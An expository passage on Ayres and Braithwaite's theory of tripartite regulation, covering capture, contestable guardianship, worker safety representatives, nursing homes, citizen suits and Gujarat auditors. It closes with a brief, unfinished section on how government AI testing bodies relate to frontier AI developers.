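Any choice of groups to empower leaves others out. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers, whose work Ayres and Braithwaite cite, wanted political parties to say in their election platforms which groups they would favour and on what conditions. Philippe Schmitter proposed giving every citizen a voucher to assign to a group, so that the state could favour the groups with the most vouchers. Ayres and Braithwaite add that the state should refuse to empower undemocratic groups and be ready to replace those that lose support.

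These proposals treat the choice of group as a question of legitimacy, but it also creates an opportunity for capture. If officials choose the group, a firm can lobby them to pick a docile one. Schmitter's vouchers would make this harder because no official would make the choice.

### The cost of capturing everyone

Suppose the law gives several groups the right to sue, and each has the same goals as an uncaptured agency. If the agency lets a firm cheat, any one group can take the firm to court and obtain the penalty that the agency should have imposed. The firm therefore gains nothing by winning over the agency and all but one of the groups.

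Whether the firm can cheat depends on the least captured body, the one with the lowest capture weight α. The firm has to push the agency and each of the N groups above the α at which they tolerate cheating, but it has no reason to push any of them further. If this costs L for each body, the total cost is (N + 1) × L, while the gain from cheating stays the same however many groups there are.

In the earlier example, the firm earned 10 by cheating a tolerant agency, 7 when both sides cooperated and 6 when both were hostile. Being able to cheat is therefore worth 3 to a firm that was cooperating and 4 to a firm in a hostile relationship. If capturing each body costs 1, the net gains are:

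| Groups able to sue | Cost of capturing everyone | Net gain for a cooperating firm | Net gain for a firm in a hostile relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −2 | −1 |

Capture pays well when the firm has only the agency to deal with. With four groups, neither firm can profit from it.

Ayres and Braithwaite think this understates the effect, because some activists cannot be bought at any price. They ask what company would be foolish enough to try to bribe Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. If one group in ten were like this, a firm facing four groups would have a 34 per cent chance of meeting at least one such group. With ten groups, the chance would be 65 per cent. If the firm did meet one, whatever it had spent on the others would be wasted.

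This is the clearest part of the case for tripartism, but it has several gaps. The simplest version has one group, not four, which raises the cost of capture only from 1 to 2, so both firms would still make a profit. The cost argument therefore needs many groups with the right to sue, even if only one of them has a seat.

The result also depends on how long capture lasts. The figures in the table hold if a firm has to win everyone over again in each round. If capture is permanent, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 values an extra 3 in every round at 30, so it would take thirty groups to make capture unprofitable.

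Tripartism is weakest against deception. A firm has to lobby the regulator and each group separately, but it can mislead them all with one false document because the groups rely on the regulator's information. A group with full access to the Federal Aviation Administration's files on the 737 MAX could have read the same outdated description of the flight-control software that misled officials. Extra groups help against deception only if they can find out what the firm is doing in some other way, as workers inside a plant often can.

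### Contestable guardianship

Public interest groups can be captured too. If a second group were added to watch the first, it would also need a watcher, and so on without end. Ayres and Braithwaite try to avoid this regress by making the existing group easy to replace, a condition they call contestable guardianship.

The idea comes from the economic theory of contestable markets, which William Baumol and colleagues developed. In this theory, even a market with very few sellers may have low prices if new firms can enter easily, because high prices would attract rivals. Similarly, the leaders of a public-interest group would hesitate to sell out if rivals inside the group were ready to challenge them for the leadership and other groups wanted their seat. If a firm bribed every existing leader, disgruntled members could leave and start a new group. In the extreme case, where anyone can become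 a watchdog at no cost, the firm would have to pay an infinite number of bribes.

In the early 1980s Braithwaite headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which sent representatives to committees that wrote technical standards. It had the resources to join only about fifty committees at a time. It turned down seats on many others "for the time being" but asked to see their drafts and minutes. The standards body warned the federation when an issue was likely to matter to consumers, because it expected the federation to find out anyway and cause trouble. The possibility that the federation's representatives would attend seems to have had some effect even when they didn't, though this is Braithwaite's account of an organisation he ran.

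He also found that the system needed little participation from ordinary members. Few consumers read the reports that the federation's representatives had to write, but some staff and former representatives did, and their objections occasionally forced a representative out. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a democracy in which people are peacefully apathetic for long periods but occasionally become active again when something alarms them.

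Contestable guardianship has the same weakness as the theory of contestable markets. Few markets are contestable in practice, and Ayres himself was among the researchers who found that American airline routes, once a favourite example, did not behave as the theory predicted. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that this does not show whether political influence can be made contestable. Cheit was more sceptical and thought it mattered who actually took part, not who could in theory.

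Contestability depends heavily on whether potential rivals can see what the group has done. For this reason, Ayres and Braithwaite want the regulator's information to go to every member of a group. If only the leaders could read the files, and had to keep them secret, nobody else could know whether they had sold out. Contestability would then disappear, and the firm could again work out how many people it needed to win over.

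Rivals must also be able to tell a sell-out from a sensible compromise, and they may not want to. Someone running to lead a union can accuse a moderate leader of selling out even if she hasn't. Contestability may therefore make leaders harder to corrupt but also more reluctant to cooperate.

### The group that always attacks

Ayres and Braithwaite's main worry about tripartism is that a zealous group might attack a cooperating firm. Regulators have a working culture that discourages unreasonable enforcement, but activist groups may attract and promote people who enjoy conflict.

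One zealous group is enough to cause damage, because the least captured body also determines whether a complying firm faces legal action. In the earlier example, a moderately captured agency with an α of 0.4 produced the highest total welfare, 14. If a group with no sympathy for the firm can also sue, then in a single round it gets 10 by suing a complying firm and 7 by leaving it alone, so it sues. The firm then has no reason to comply, and total welfare falls to 12. This is better than the 10 that results when everyone tolerates cheating, but the group has prevented efficient capture along with harmful capture.

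Ayres and Braithwaite give several reasons a group might prefer to fight. Union leaders can sometimes win more votes with a glorious defeat than with a negotiated improvement. An environmental group that thrives on conflict may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. Some activists want a political career, and their party may benefit from a struggle that leaves the group's members worse off. Politicians in the Australian Labor Party commonly complained that groups preferred a "warm inner glow" to results.

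Ayres and Braithwaite borrow their general explanation from the political scientist Murray Edelman, who argued that large, scattered publics tend to get symbolic rewards while small, organised interests get tangible ones. A campaign may celebrate the passage of a law and find ten years later that nobody has enforced it. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that groups pursue symbolic victories when they are shut out of real ones, and that they would care more about results if they had real power.

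#### Why an ignorant group attacks

They support this with a simple calculation. Suppose a group has no idea whether a firm is complying and puts the probability at p. Using the same payoffs as before, where T is 10, R is 7, P is 6 and S is 0, the group expects:

- from attacking: p × T + (1 − p) × P
- from leaving the firm alone: p × R + (1 − p) × S

T is larger than R and P is larger than S, so attacking is better for every value of p. Even if the group is 90 per cent sure that the firm is complying, it expects a payoff of 9.6 from attacking and 6.3 from leaving the firm alone.

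A group that tries to play tit-for-tat without good information will also sometimes attack a firm that has complied and sometimes spare one that has cheated, and both errors make cheating more attractive. Suppose enforcement is left to the group, which misjudges what the firm has done with probability e, whether the firm complied or cheated. A complying firm then expects 7(1 − e), and a cheating firm expects 6(1 − e) + 10e. The firm does better by complying only if the group is wrong less than once in eleven times.

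Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that tripartism would make groups less aggressive, because it would give them the regulator's information and a continuing role. Joel Rogers thought, as Scholz did of labour groups, that aggressive groups were often weak and ignored their future interests because they might not survive.

#### Does including a group moderate it?

The calculation proves less than it seems to, because information alone does not change the group's best move. In a single round, a group that knows exactly what the firm has done also does best by attacking. Attacking gives it 10 rather than 7 if the firm has complied, and 6 rather than 0 if the firm has cheated. To become less aggressive, the group must also have some sympathy for the firm or expect to deal with it again.

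Sympathy for the firm, α, makes a difference when it lies between the two thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6. A group with an α of 0.4 attacks if it thinks the firm is as likely to be cheating as complying, because it expects a payoff of 6 from attacking and 5.5 from leaving the firm alone. If it knew what the firm had done, it would attack only if the firm had cheated. Information therefore moderates a group that is already fairly reasonable, but not one that cares nothing for the firm and does not expect to meet it again.

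Expecting to meet again sustains cooperation if the group values the future enough. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat needs a discount factor of at least 0.75. A leader who discounts next year's results by 5 per cent and sees a 30 per cent chance of losing her post has a discount factor of about 0.67, so she does better by attacking now. Contestable guardianship deliberately makes leaders insecure, which can destroy the patience that cooperation needs. Ayres and Braithwaite want leaders to be replaceable but expect challenges to be rare, which would reduce the problem. Long terms of office for representatives, with removal only for misconduct, might be a better compromise.

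Ayres and Braithwaite have limited real-world evidence. Braithwaite watched leaders of the Australian Council of Trade Unions negotiate with business and government for four years, and saw them consistently prefer cooperation to quick victories. He and Ayres say the same of the Swedish trade union confederation. But these were national organisations with millions of members between them and a secure place in politics. Governments may also have been willing to work with them because they were already moderate.

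Some groups also have principles that don't depend on the payoffs. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a union that insists on spending millions to dig out trapped miners, even if this leaves no money for safety improvements that would probably save more lives. An environmental group may hold that no economic benefit can justify the extinction of a species. Better information would not turn either group into a tit-for-tat player, and Ayres and Braithwaite think there are good moral arguments for reasoning from such principles.

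The courts offer some protection against a zealous group that wants to punish a complying firm, because the group has to persuade a judge against the evidence of both the firm and the agency. The protection is incomplete, because a firm that wins still has to pay for its defence and judges may sympathise with the group. R. Shep Melnick, who studied American clean-air litigation, found that judges had read and accepted the literature on capture and sided with groups that wanted to narrow the agency's discretion, which made cooperative enforcement harder. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that those groups had little influence before a case reached court. They argue that a group that helps to negotiate the original deal can get more for less money and would treat a lawsuit as an admission of failure.

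This expectation is reasonable for a group that wants practical results and has a secure seat. It is much less convincing for a group that raises money through conflict, and Ayres and Braithwaite would have to rely on members to notice that such a group was achieving nothing.

### Power, trust and dialogue

The economic argument treats the firm and the agency as equals and assumes that people calculate their own interests. Ayres and Braithwaite add an empowerment argument, which starts from the inequality between the parties. A compact industry organises more easily than the scattered public, so firms have more influence than voters over how officials apply a law, even where voters shaped its content.

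A bargaining example shows how a group could correct this. Suppose a law sets a standard of 100. The agency asks for 100, the firm asks for 60, and they settle halfway at 80. If a group then joins the negotiation and asks for 140, the midpoint between the highest and lowest demands becomes 100, the legal standard. The result would be further from the law than the original settlement only if the group asked for more than 180.

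Ayres and Braithwaite think such extreme demands are unlikely to succeed, partly because groups rarely match an industry's power. They also note that it is easier to appeal against a regulator that demands more than the law requires than against one that demands less. But they treat the firm's opening demand as fixed. If the firm expected the group to ask for 140, it could ask for 20, and the result would be 80 again.

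They also argue that power creates trust. An employer has little reason to earn the trust of an ordinary worker, but he has a good reason if that worker becomes a safety representative who can stop production. Once the two trust each other, they can settle problems themselves instead of leaving the outcome to a court or a strike. Both then have more control than before, even though the employer gave up some power.

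The agency benefits too, because it can punish a firm without seeming hostile. It can point out that the public interest group will go to court if the agency doesn't act. Ayres and Braithwaite say that regulators who want to be tough while staying on good terms with a firm already leak information to such groups for this reason.

A group also makes it harder for officials to avoid conflict by letting cheats go. In the earlier example, inspectors who disliked conflict let cheats go if the unpleasantness of enforcing the law was above 6. Suppose a group's protests give letting a cheat go an unpleasantness of 3. The inspectors will now punish cheats as long as the unpleasantness of enforcement is below 9. But if the group protests just as loudly when inspectors overlook a technicality, it pushes them back towards harassing honest firms.

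#### What dialogue adds

One of the three parties may know things that the other two don't. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a nursing home that agrees with an inspector to stop serving cold food. The inspector returns only once a year, but the residents eat the food every day, so a residents' council is best placed to see whether the home keeps its promise. The bedridden president of one American council told Braithwaite's team, "A lot of things you have to live it in order to see it." Such information is the best safeguard against one false document misleading everyone, because the firm does not control it.

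Dialogue can also prevent bad compromises. Suppose a group lobbies for policies A, B, C and D because it cares about A and B, while the industry lobbies for W, X, Y and Z because it cares about Y and Z. Politicians who hear from each side separately may adopt A, B, Y and Z, a combination that makes no sense. If the two sides talked to each other, they might quickly agree that this was the worst option.

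Including a public interest group in negotiations also helps protect firms from paying twice. A firm may agree on a pollution plan with the agency and install the equipment, only for an environmental group to discover the plan and force the agency to demand something else. This is less likely if the group helped write the plan.

Finally, Ayres and Braithwaite expect face-to-face dialogue to change what people want. Executives who meet the people their firm has harmed may come to see breaking the law as wrong, not just expensive. This argument relies on Braithwaite's contested idea of condemning the offence while accepting the offender. A group that negotiates with a firm every month is more likely to do that than one that attacks it in the press.

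The same process can soften the group. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that trust may make people easier to capture, but they want every party to give some weight (α) to the others' interests, up to 0.5. This is safe in the main example, where officials tolerate cheating only when α is above 0.6, and in other cases if the firm is sincere. A firm that gives the public's interests half the weight values cheating at 5 and cooperating at 7, so it complies.

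A firm that pretends to care is more dangerous. If mutual hostility is worse, with P at 2 instead of 6, officials and groups tolerate cheating once α exceeds 0.2. A persuasive executive who raises α to 0.5 for all of them in the same meetings can then cheat without punishment. Joint meetings may also make lobbying cheaper, because the executive can befriend the official and the group's representative at the same time, but the cost argument assumes that the firm has to win over each body separately.

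Ayres and Braithwaite also ask whether having a third party present might make the other two less candid. They offer no general solution. In some Australian committees that Braithwaite attended, the parties met in pairs as well as together, and this worked fairly well. Ayres and Braithwaite accept private talks as long as the parties eventually bring the resulting agreements to everyone for open discussion.

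### Limits that Ayres and Braithwaite accept

Ayres and Braithwaite say tripartism will not work if the weaker party has no power base and no information base. A legal right to take part is of little use to a worker without a union who has nobody to ask about a chemical and can't afford a lawyer. They want the state to pay for legal aid, technical information and expert consultants. This would make the weaker party depend on the government for money, which could become another route to capture, though Schmitter's vouchers would reduce the risk.

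Ayres and Braithwaite see little prospect that consumer representatives, even with expert help, will have as much influence as industry engineers on a committee that writes product standards. They hope instead that a technically literate representative can be a credible watchdog who makes the engineers more mindful of consumers and raises the alarm if they aren't. This is much less than the economic model requires, since a group that can't judge the engineers' work may easily be wrong more than once in eleven times.

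Ayres and Braithwaite worried more that public interest groups would be too weak than that they would be too aggressive. The few field studies available to them suggested that groups were more likely to be disorganised, apathetic or deferential. If so, the main risk is that a group will take part in regulation without using its powers, and its presence will make a captured agency look respectable.

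*Tripartism* calls the case for tripartism "purely theoretical", and the book says the idea is not a practical proposal ready for use. Ayres and Braithwaite had not compared its costs with those of ordinary regulation, and they expected its results to depend on the country, the industry and its history. They wanted governments to experiment with it and researchers to find out where it failed.

### Networked escalation

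Braithwaite (2005) proposes that weak regulators enlist other organisations, an idea that has something in common with tripartism. In *Responsive regulation and developing economies*, he notes that the severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid are expensive for a poor country. He credits the alternative, networked escalation, to the regulatory scholar Peter Drahos.

When a firm resists, the regulator brings in another partner instead of imposing a harsher penalty, and adds more partners if the firm still resists. *Regulatory Capitalism* (Braithwaite, 2008) gives the example of a securities regulator in a developing country that gets a multinational accounting firm to report on one of its own clients and check whether the client fixes the problems. An aviation regulator might ask the US Federal Aviation Administration to help it stand up to an airline, and a health regulator might ask the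 US Food and Drug Administration to audit an unsafe drug trial.

This can work in rich countries too. Braithwaite and his colleagues found that British nursing home inspectorates had weak powers and few resources but still improved homes a lot. When inspectors published scathing reports on the internet, banks became reluctant to lend to the homes. This works even if the banks care only about getting their money back. Large chemical companies play a similar role in the industry's Responsible Care scheme, which makes them answer for how the small firms they trade with handle their products. They deal with those firms more often than any government inspector could visit.

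Braithwaite accepts that responsive regulation is worrying in a corrupt country, because it gives officials more discretion that they could sell for bribes. He argues that networking with partners outside the agency reduces the benefits of capture and corruption, since a firm has more people to win over. This resembles the argument that tripartism makes capture harder, but these partners may have no seat in negotiations, no right to see the regulator's files and no power to sue. If the regulator alone decides which partners to involve, a captured regulator can choose not to involve any.

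Networking protects against capture only if outsiders can act without the regulator's invitation. Campaign groups and foreign regulators sometimes do, and Braithwaite notes that partners can enlist a regulator as well as be enlisted by one. He also recommends qui tam suits, which let a private person sue on the state's behalf and collect a share of the money recovered, though only the first person to file gets the reward. An official who takes a bribe from an executive to settle a fraud case cheaply therefore has to worry that anyone who knows the facts might sue, including the executive's accomplices.

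## Public-interest groups as regulators in practice

By 1992, several schemes had given workers or campaigners part of what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Construction workers in California got a seat on a committee that took over from government inspectors. Workers in Victoria got information, a place beside the inspector and some power to enforce. American environmental groups got the right to sue but no seat in negotiations.

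### Safety committees in California

In 1979, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, agreed to stop routine inspections of a nuclear power station under construction at San Onofre. Two workers and two managers inspected the site instead, under a five-page agreement between the agency, the building unions and the contractor, Bechtel. Cal/OSHA later extended the arrangement, known as the Cooperative Compliance Program, to seven sites run by five companies. *Reforming the Workplace* (Rees, 1988) is the main history of the program.

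The committee solved most problems easily. One member raised a hazard, another suggested a fix, and the rest agreed, often without anyone checking what the regulations required. Bechtel's safety director claimed that the committee could deal with a problem in 17 minutes, while Cal/OSHA took 17 days to respond to a complaint.

In serious disagreements, however, managers refused to make any change unless the workers could show that the regulations required it. If the two sides couldn't agree on what a rule meant, they could call in an official to decide, but they rarely did. One labour representative told Rees that the superintendent on his committee announced decisions without explaining them, because he thought explanations would weaken his position.

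This study was one of the field studies behind Ayres and Braithwaite's worry about weak groups, but it also complicates their dislike of detailed rules. The workers had only the rules to bargain with in a dispute, so an agency that replaced the rules with broad discretion would have left them with less bargaining power.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Relief From OSHA* (1986) that injuries at San Onofre fell by 40 per cent over two years. The hazards on a building site change as the work progresses, and the inspectors had withdrawn midway through construction, so each contractor's record on similar projects is a better comparison. All five contractors had improved on that record. However, Cal/OSHA had picked companies with exemplary records, and the contractors told Rees that they took part mainly to save on injury compensation. The committees therefore worked where managers already wanted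 fewer accidents.

The federal agency, OSHA, copied the programme in 1982 but opened it to non-union employers and let manufacturers choose a version in which workers did not have to join inspections. Only 66 companies applied in three years, and OSHA accepted 19. Their accident rates fell from an already low level, but this is weak evidence about what worker participation adds.

### Elected representatives in Victoria

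The Australian state of Victoria gave workers much more power in its Occupational Health and Safety Act of 1985. Workers elect a safety representative, whom the union nominates if the workplace has one. She can inspect the workplace, accompany a government inspector and see the employer's information about hazards. She can also stop work that poses an immediate danger, or issue a provisional improvement notice, which orders the employer to fix a breach. If the employer disputes the notice, an inspector decides. The representative cannot prosecute, but in its 1985 guidelines the government committed to prosecuting, as a general rule, when a representative reported that an employer had ignored a notice.

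This comes close to tripartism on a large scale. Ayres and Braithwaite counted about 14,000 representatives in Victoria and 200 inspectors, or about seventy representatives for each inspector.

Employers had feared that representatives would use these powers to win industrial disputes. An official of a major employers' organisation later conceded that this had happened only in isolated cases. Kit Carson, Cathy Henenberg and their colleagues in the La Trobe/Melbourne Occupational Health and Safety Project followed the first years of the Act for *Victorian Occupational Health and Safety*. They surveyed 239 representatives, mostly in 1987, and found that few had used their strongest powers even once:

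| Power | All 239 representatives | The 24 with advanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the workplace | 61% | 96% |
| Ask the employer for information | 36% | 75% |
| Ask to be consulted about changes | 31% | 75% |
| Order work to stop | 23% | 50% |
| Accompany an inspector | 20% | 58% |
| Issue an improvement notice | 11% | 29% |

The figures were probably lower across all 14,000 representatives. The researchers reached their sample through training courses, mostly run by the unions, and more than three-quarters of those sampled came from workplaces with at least fifty staff. Carson, Henenberg and colleagues also suspected that many of the reported stoppages were traditional union bans on a machine or a product, which workers could have imposed without the Act. The representatives with advanced training had been in the job longer, so the training may not explain why they did more.

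#### Why representatives held back

Representatives were afraid of what managers would do to them. One got a talk about job security after he issued a notice. A union official said that a council worker who issued one could end up on the tar cart for a month. In a country town, if a notice took the shire's grader off the road, everyone at the pub and the football club would know who had issued it.

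In the game from earlier sections, punishing a cheating firm was worth 6 to the public and letting it go was worth 0. If fifty workers share that gain equally, their representative's share is 0.12. She suffers any reprisal alone, so a fairly small threat is enough to stop her unless she cares about her colleagues' safety as well as her own. Many representatives evidently did, or they would not have taken the job. But an elected worker on the shop floor is in a much weaker position than the group in Ayres and Braithwaite's model, which they treated as a single player that gains whatever the public gains.

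Notices may have more effect than their low use suggests, since a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. One representative said that managers "start flapping" at the mention of a notice. Another closed a mine in a historical park because of power failures, over the manager's objections, and found that management took her more seriously afterwards. These were the more confident representatives, though, and Carson, Henenberg and colleagues warned against treating them as typical.

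Even with a legal right to information, representatives could struggle to get it. One asked for the manufacturer's safety data on a chemical, waited weeks, and received a half-typed sheet that his managers had copied from the side of the drum. He got the real document only because he knew what it should look like and that the law entitled him to it.

Representatives often did not accompany inspectors on their visits. Inspectors sometimes spoke only to managers and left, or relied on the employer to tell the representative that they had been. One representative who did accompany an inspector realised that the inspector belonged to the same club as the manager, and decided to ask for someone from Melbourne next time. A third party can notice this kind of closeness, but that helps only if they can turn to another official.

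Representatives also depended on an inspectorate that was reluctant to enforce the law. Up to May 1988, inspectors across the state issued an average of 73 formal notices a month. Many preferred to leave an informal report, which employers often mistook for a legal order. One inspector sent in a proposed prosecution and got it back fourteen months later with a comment that it was now a bit stale. Employers had less reason to fear a representative's notice if it ended up with officials like these.

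Unions were the obvious source of help, but they had little to give. One large union had a single safety officer for 27,000 members, and only about half of the state's representatives had received training. Of the representatives surveyed, 31 per cent had asked their union for help, compared with 75 per cent of those with advanced training. Training therefore seems to increase demand for outside support, although the Act's designers had hoped workplaces would look after themselves.

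### Unions and injury rates

Carson, Henenberg and colleagues thought it too early to measure whether the Act had made work safer. The best evidence comes from comparisons between unionised and non-unionised workplaces. Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl (1995) used a 1990 survey of British manufacturing plants and found fewer injuries where unions appointed all the worker representatives on a joint safety committee than where managers alone decided safety matters.

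Alison Morantz compared American underground coal mines between 1993 and 2010. Unionised mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths, but they reported more injuries in total. Morantz thought this was probably because their workers report minor injuries more fully, and she trusted the figures for deaths and serious injuries because these are hard to hide. Unions may therefore change how many injuries get reported as well as how many happen, which matters for Scholz's finding that enforcement was less effective where workers complained more.

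These studies can't prove that unions caused the difference, because unionised mines may differ from other mines in ways that researchers can't observe. But unions could plausibly have caused it by strengthening enforcement. American law lets a workers' representative accompany a federal inspector, and David Weil (1991) found that workers in unionised plants used this right more. OSHA also inspected those plants more often, spent longer there and imposed higher penalties.

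Safety committees seem to do less without a union behind them. In 1990, Oregon's legislature required joint safety committees in both unionised and non-unionised workplaces. Weil later found that the requirement widened the gap in enforcement between the two. All the workers had the same legal right to a committee, but only unionised workers had an organisation that could help them use it.

### Nursing home residents

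Ayres and Braithwaite chose nursing homes as a hard test of tripartism. Residents are often ill, poor and afraid to complain, and most can't easily move to another home, so if tripartism could work there, it could probably work anywhere.

In their proposal, inspectors would rely on residents more than on medical records, which the home controls. An elected residents' council would send a representative to the meeting at the end of the inspection, with a lawyer or other adviser if it wished, and help negotiate the plan for correcting problems. Any resident could ask for the report. The council could take the home to court on the same terms as the government, and the state would pay for advocacy groups with lawyers to act for it.

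Australia adopted the part about listening to residents. From 1987, federal inspectors spent much of each visit talking to residents, and they judged nursing homes against 31 broad standards that described results for them. American inspectors had to apply more than 500 detailed rules. To test whether the Australian approach made inspections subjective, Braithwaite and his colleagues had an independent observer rate the same homes. The observer's ratings closely matched the inspectors'.

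No Australian government gave residents' councils the power to enforce the standards. In *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite looked back on the system and criticised nursing home regulation mainly for ritualism, in which people follow the proper procedures but lose sight of their purpose. A residents' council is vulnerable to this if staff organise its meetings and it can only offer opinions, because it can then meet every month without changing anything.

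A new system in 1997 required homes to earn accreditation. Assessors gave notice of their main visits, and homes got their documents in order beforehand. In 2016, Oakden, a state-run home in South Australia for older people with severe mental illness or dementia, met all 44 required standards. The family of one resident, Bob Spriggs, then complained about his unexplained bruises and an overdose of medication. The state's chief psychiatrist investigated and found such poor care that the government closed the home in 2017.

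Oakden's residents could hardly have run a council or a lawsuit. Relatives raised the alarm; they visited often and did not depend on the home for their own care. This suggests that the right third party for a nursing home may be families or independent advocates as much as the residents themselves. Since December 2022, Australian providers have had to offer residents and their families, at least once a year, the chance to set up an advisory body. Providers must consider the body's views and reply in writing, but it cannot enforce anything.

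### Suing polluters

American environmental law gives outsiders the strongest version of the third grant. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972, a citizen can sue a company that breaks its pollution limits. The citizen must first give the company and the government 60 days' notice and can't sue if the government is already prosecuting diligently. Any fine goes to the US Treasury, but the court can order the company to pay a successful citizen's legal costs.

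Environmental groups have used these powers, mainly against water polluters, much more than Victoria's representatives used theirs. The Clean Water Act requires companies to measure their own discharges and file the results, which anyone can read. A group can therefore prove a breach by comparing a company's reports with its permit, without entering the plant or asking an official for help. Suits increased in the early 1980s, as the Environmental Protection Agency cut back its own enforcement.

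A case from South Carolina shows what public-interest groups can add. Laidlaw, which ran a waste incinerator there, exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. In 1992 Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue. Laidlaw then asked the state agency to sue it first, drafted the agency's complaint and paid the filing fee. Laidlaw and the agency settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge ruled that the state had not prosecuted diligently and let the group's suit go ahead. He found that Laidlaw had saved about $1.1m by not complying and fined it $405,800. In 2000 the Supreme Court confirmed the group's right to sue.

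This resembles harmful capture, because the agency had tolerated a firm it knew was cheating, and one group that refused to tolerate this was enough to bring a penalty. But the judge found no proof that the mercury had harmed the river. Friends of the Earth had chosen a case where the breach was easy to prove, and an agency with the same lawyers and money might have used them against a more dangerous polluter.

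Michael Greve (1990) made this a general complaint. He argued that groups sued where the paperwork made winning easy, and that some settlements paid for environmental projects the groups favoured. Companies had an incentive to agree, because money spent on a project looked better than a fine and could replace part of one. On this view, groups' need for income shapes which violations they pursue. Such groups are the closest real example of the zealous group that Ayres and Braithwaite feared, though money and convenient evidence drive them more than a love of conflict.

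Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack (2010) used data on American wastewater plants to examine whether private suits fill gaps that the government leaves. They found that the suits led public agencies to inspect less, but they found no similar fall in official penalties. The drop in inspections is sensible if agencies are moving inspectors to places that nobody else is watching, but if they are just inspecting less overall, some of the benefit of the suits is lost.

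The Supreme Court also limited what a group can punish when it decided in 1987 that citizens can't sue under the Clean Water Act for violations that are entirely in the past. A company can therefore avoid a suit by returning to compliance within the 60-day notice period, and it keeps whatever it saved by polluting. Unlike a player of tit-for-tat, the group has to forgive before it has retaliated, so only the government can make past violations unprofitable.

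### Auditors in Gujarat

Third parties may also give up their independence for pay. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a different arrangement over two years with the state regulator and 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random for the new rules. The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

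Under the old rules, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For particulates, the fine dust in smoke, they reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit, when 59 per cent actually were. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

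Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the regulator chose and paid them. Their dishonesty therefore depended on the arrangement rather than on their character. Makkai and Braithwaite had come to a similar view of nursing home inspectors. Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence on any third party discussed here, but the experiment tested several changes together, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from the central payment and how much from the repeat measurements. The plants also had good reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could close them or have their water and electricity cut off.

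The same four researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat, which they published as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors had already been using their judgement to visit the most extreme polluters, and the random visits found fewer of them. Outside checks had improved the auditors' reports, but choosing plants at random instead of by the inspectors' judgement made inspections less useful. This supports part of the argument for closeness, since the inspectors seem to have known where to look.

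### Who can afford to enforce

The same person rarely had both inside knowledge and the freedom to act on it. The safety representative depended on the employer for her job, the resident on the home for her care, and the auditor on the plant for his fee. All three could see things that outsiders could not, but they had good reason to keep quiet. Environmental groups did not depend on the companies they sued and were the most willing to enforce the law, but they knew only what companies had to publish.

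Ayres and Braithwaite partly anticipated this. They doubted that most safety representatives would take enforcement action against their own employer, and thought salaried lawyers would probably have to do it. Their main remedy for a weak group was more money and expertise. The evidence suggests that the source of the money matters at least as much. Gujarat's auditors had expertise and an income, but still reported falsely until the plants they audited were no longer the ones paying them.

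Unions come closest to combining the two, because a member inside the workplace can pass information to an official the employer can't sack. Victorian law now provides for this link by letting union officials obtain permits to enter workplaces and carry out safety inspections, as the Victorian Government's *Independent Review of Employee Representatives Interim Report* (2025) sets out. Victoria also still has safety representatives, whose role turned forty in October 2025, an anniversary the union-run site OHS Reps marked in *Celebrating 40 Years of Victorian Employee Health and Safety Reps*. This link depends on workers having a union to call, and even in the 1980s the smallest Victorian workplaces rarely had a representative.

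## Cooperation and escalation between states and frontier AI developers

Governments have so far dealt with frontier AI developers mostly through private relationships between officials and individual companies, the two-party half of Ayres and Braithwaite's theory. Two public bodies that know the companies especially well, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models, often before public release. In 2026 the US government renamed its centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

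Neither body writes binding rules or can penalise a firm, so neither is a regulator in Colin Scott's sense. But any future regulator would probably rely on their staff and inherit their relationships.

### How close the testing bodies are to developers

Both bodies meet the four conditions that Grabosky and Braithwaite associated with few convictions:

| Condition | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
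|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Agreements with five developers |
| One industry | Advanced AI | Advanced AI |
| Repeated contact | Had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 | Tests models before and after release |
| Staff from the industry | Its chief scientist previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Its first head of AI safety previously worked at OpenAI |

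The small number of firms matters most, because it was the only one of the four factors that fully held up under Grabosky and Braithwaite's controls. Company size also suggests that prosecution would be rare, since most frontier developers are very large companies or have one as a major investor, and the Australian agencies that dealt with very large companies hardly ever prosecuted.

The US centre also depends on the industry for some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions that the centre and Scale AI developed together to measure how much a model helps with chemistry that could be useful or harmful. Scale prepares data for AI developers, and Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025. Scale sensibly argues that governments need tests the models have never seen, but Scale knows the questions and is itself a supplier to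 the industry.

América TeVé reports in *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* that the US centre gets $10m a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. The centre could not build many tests on that budget without help from companies.

### What the testing agreements allow

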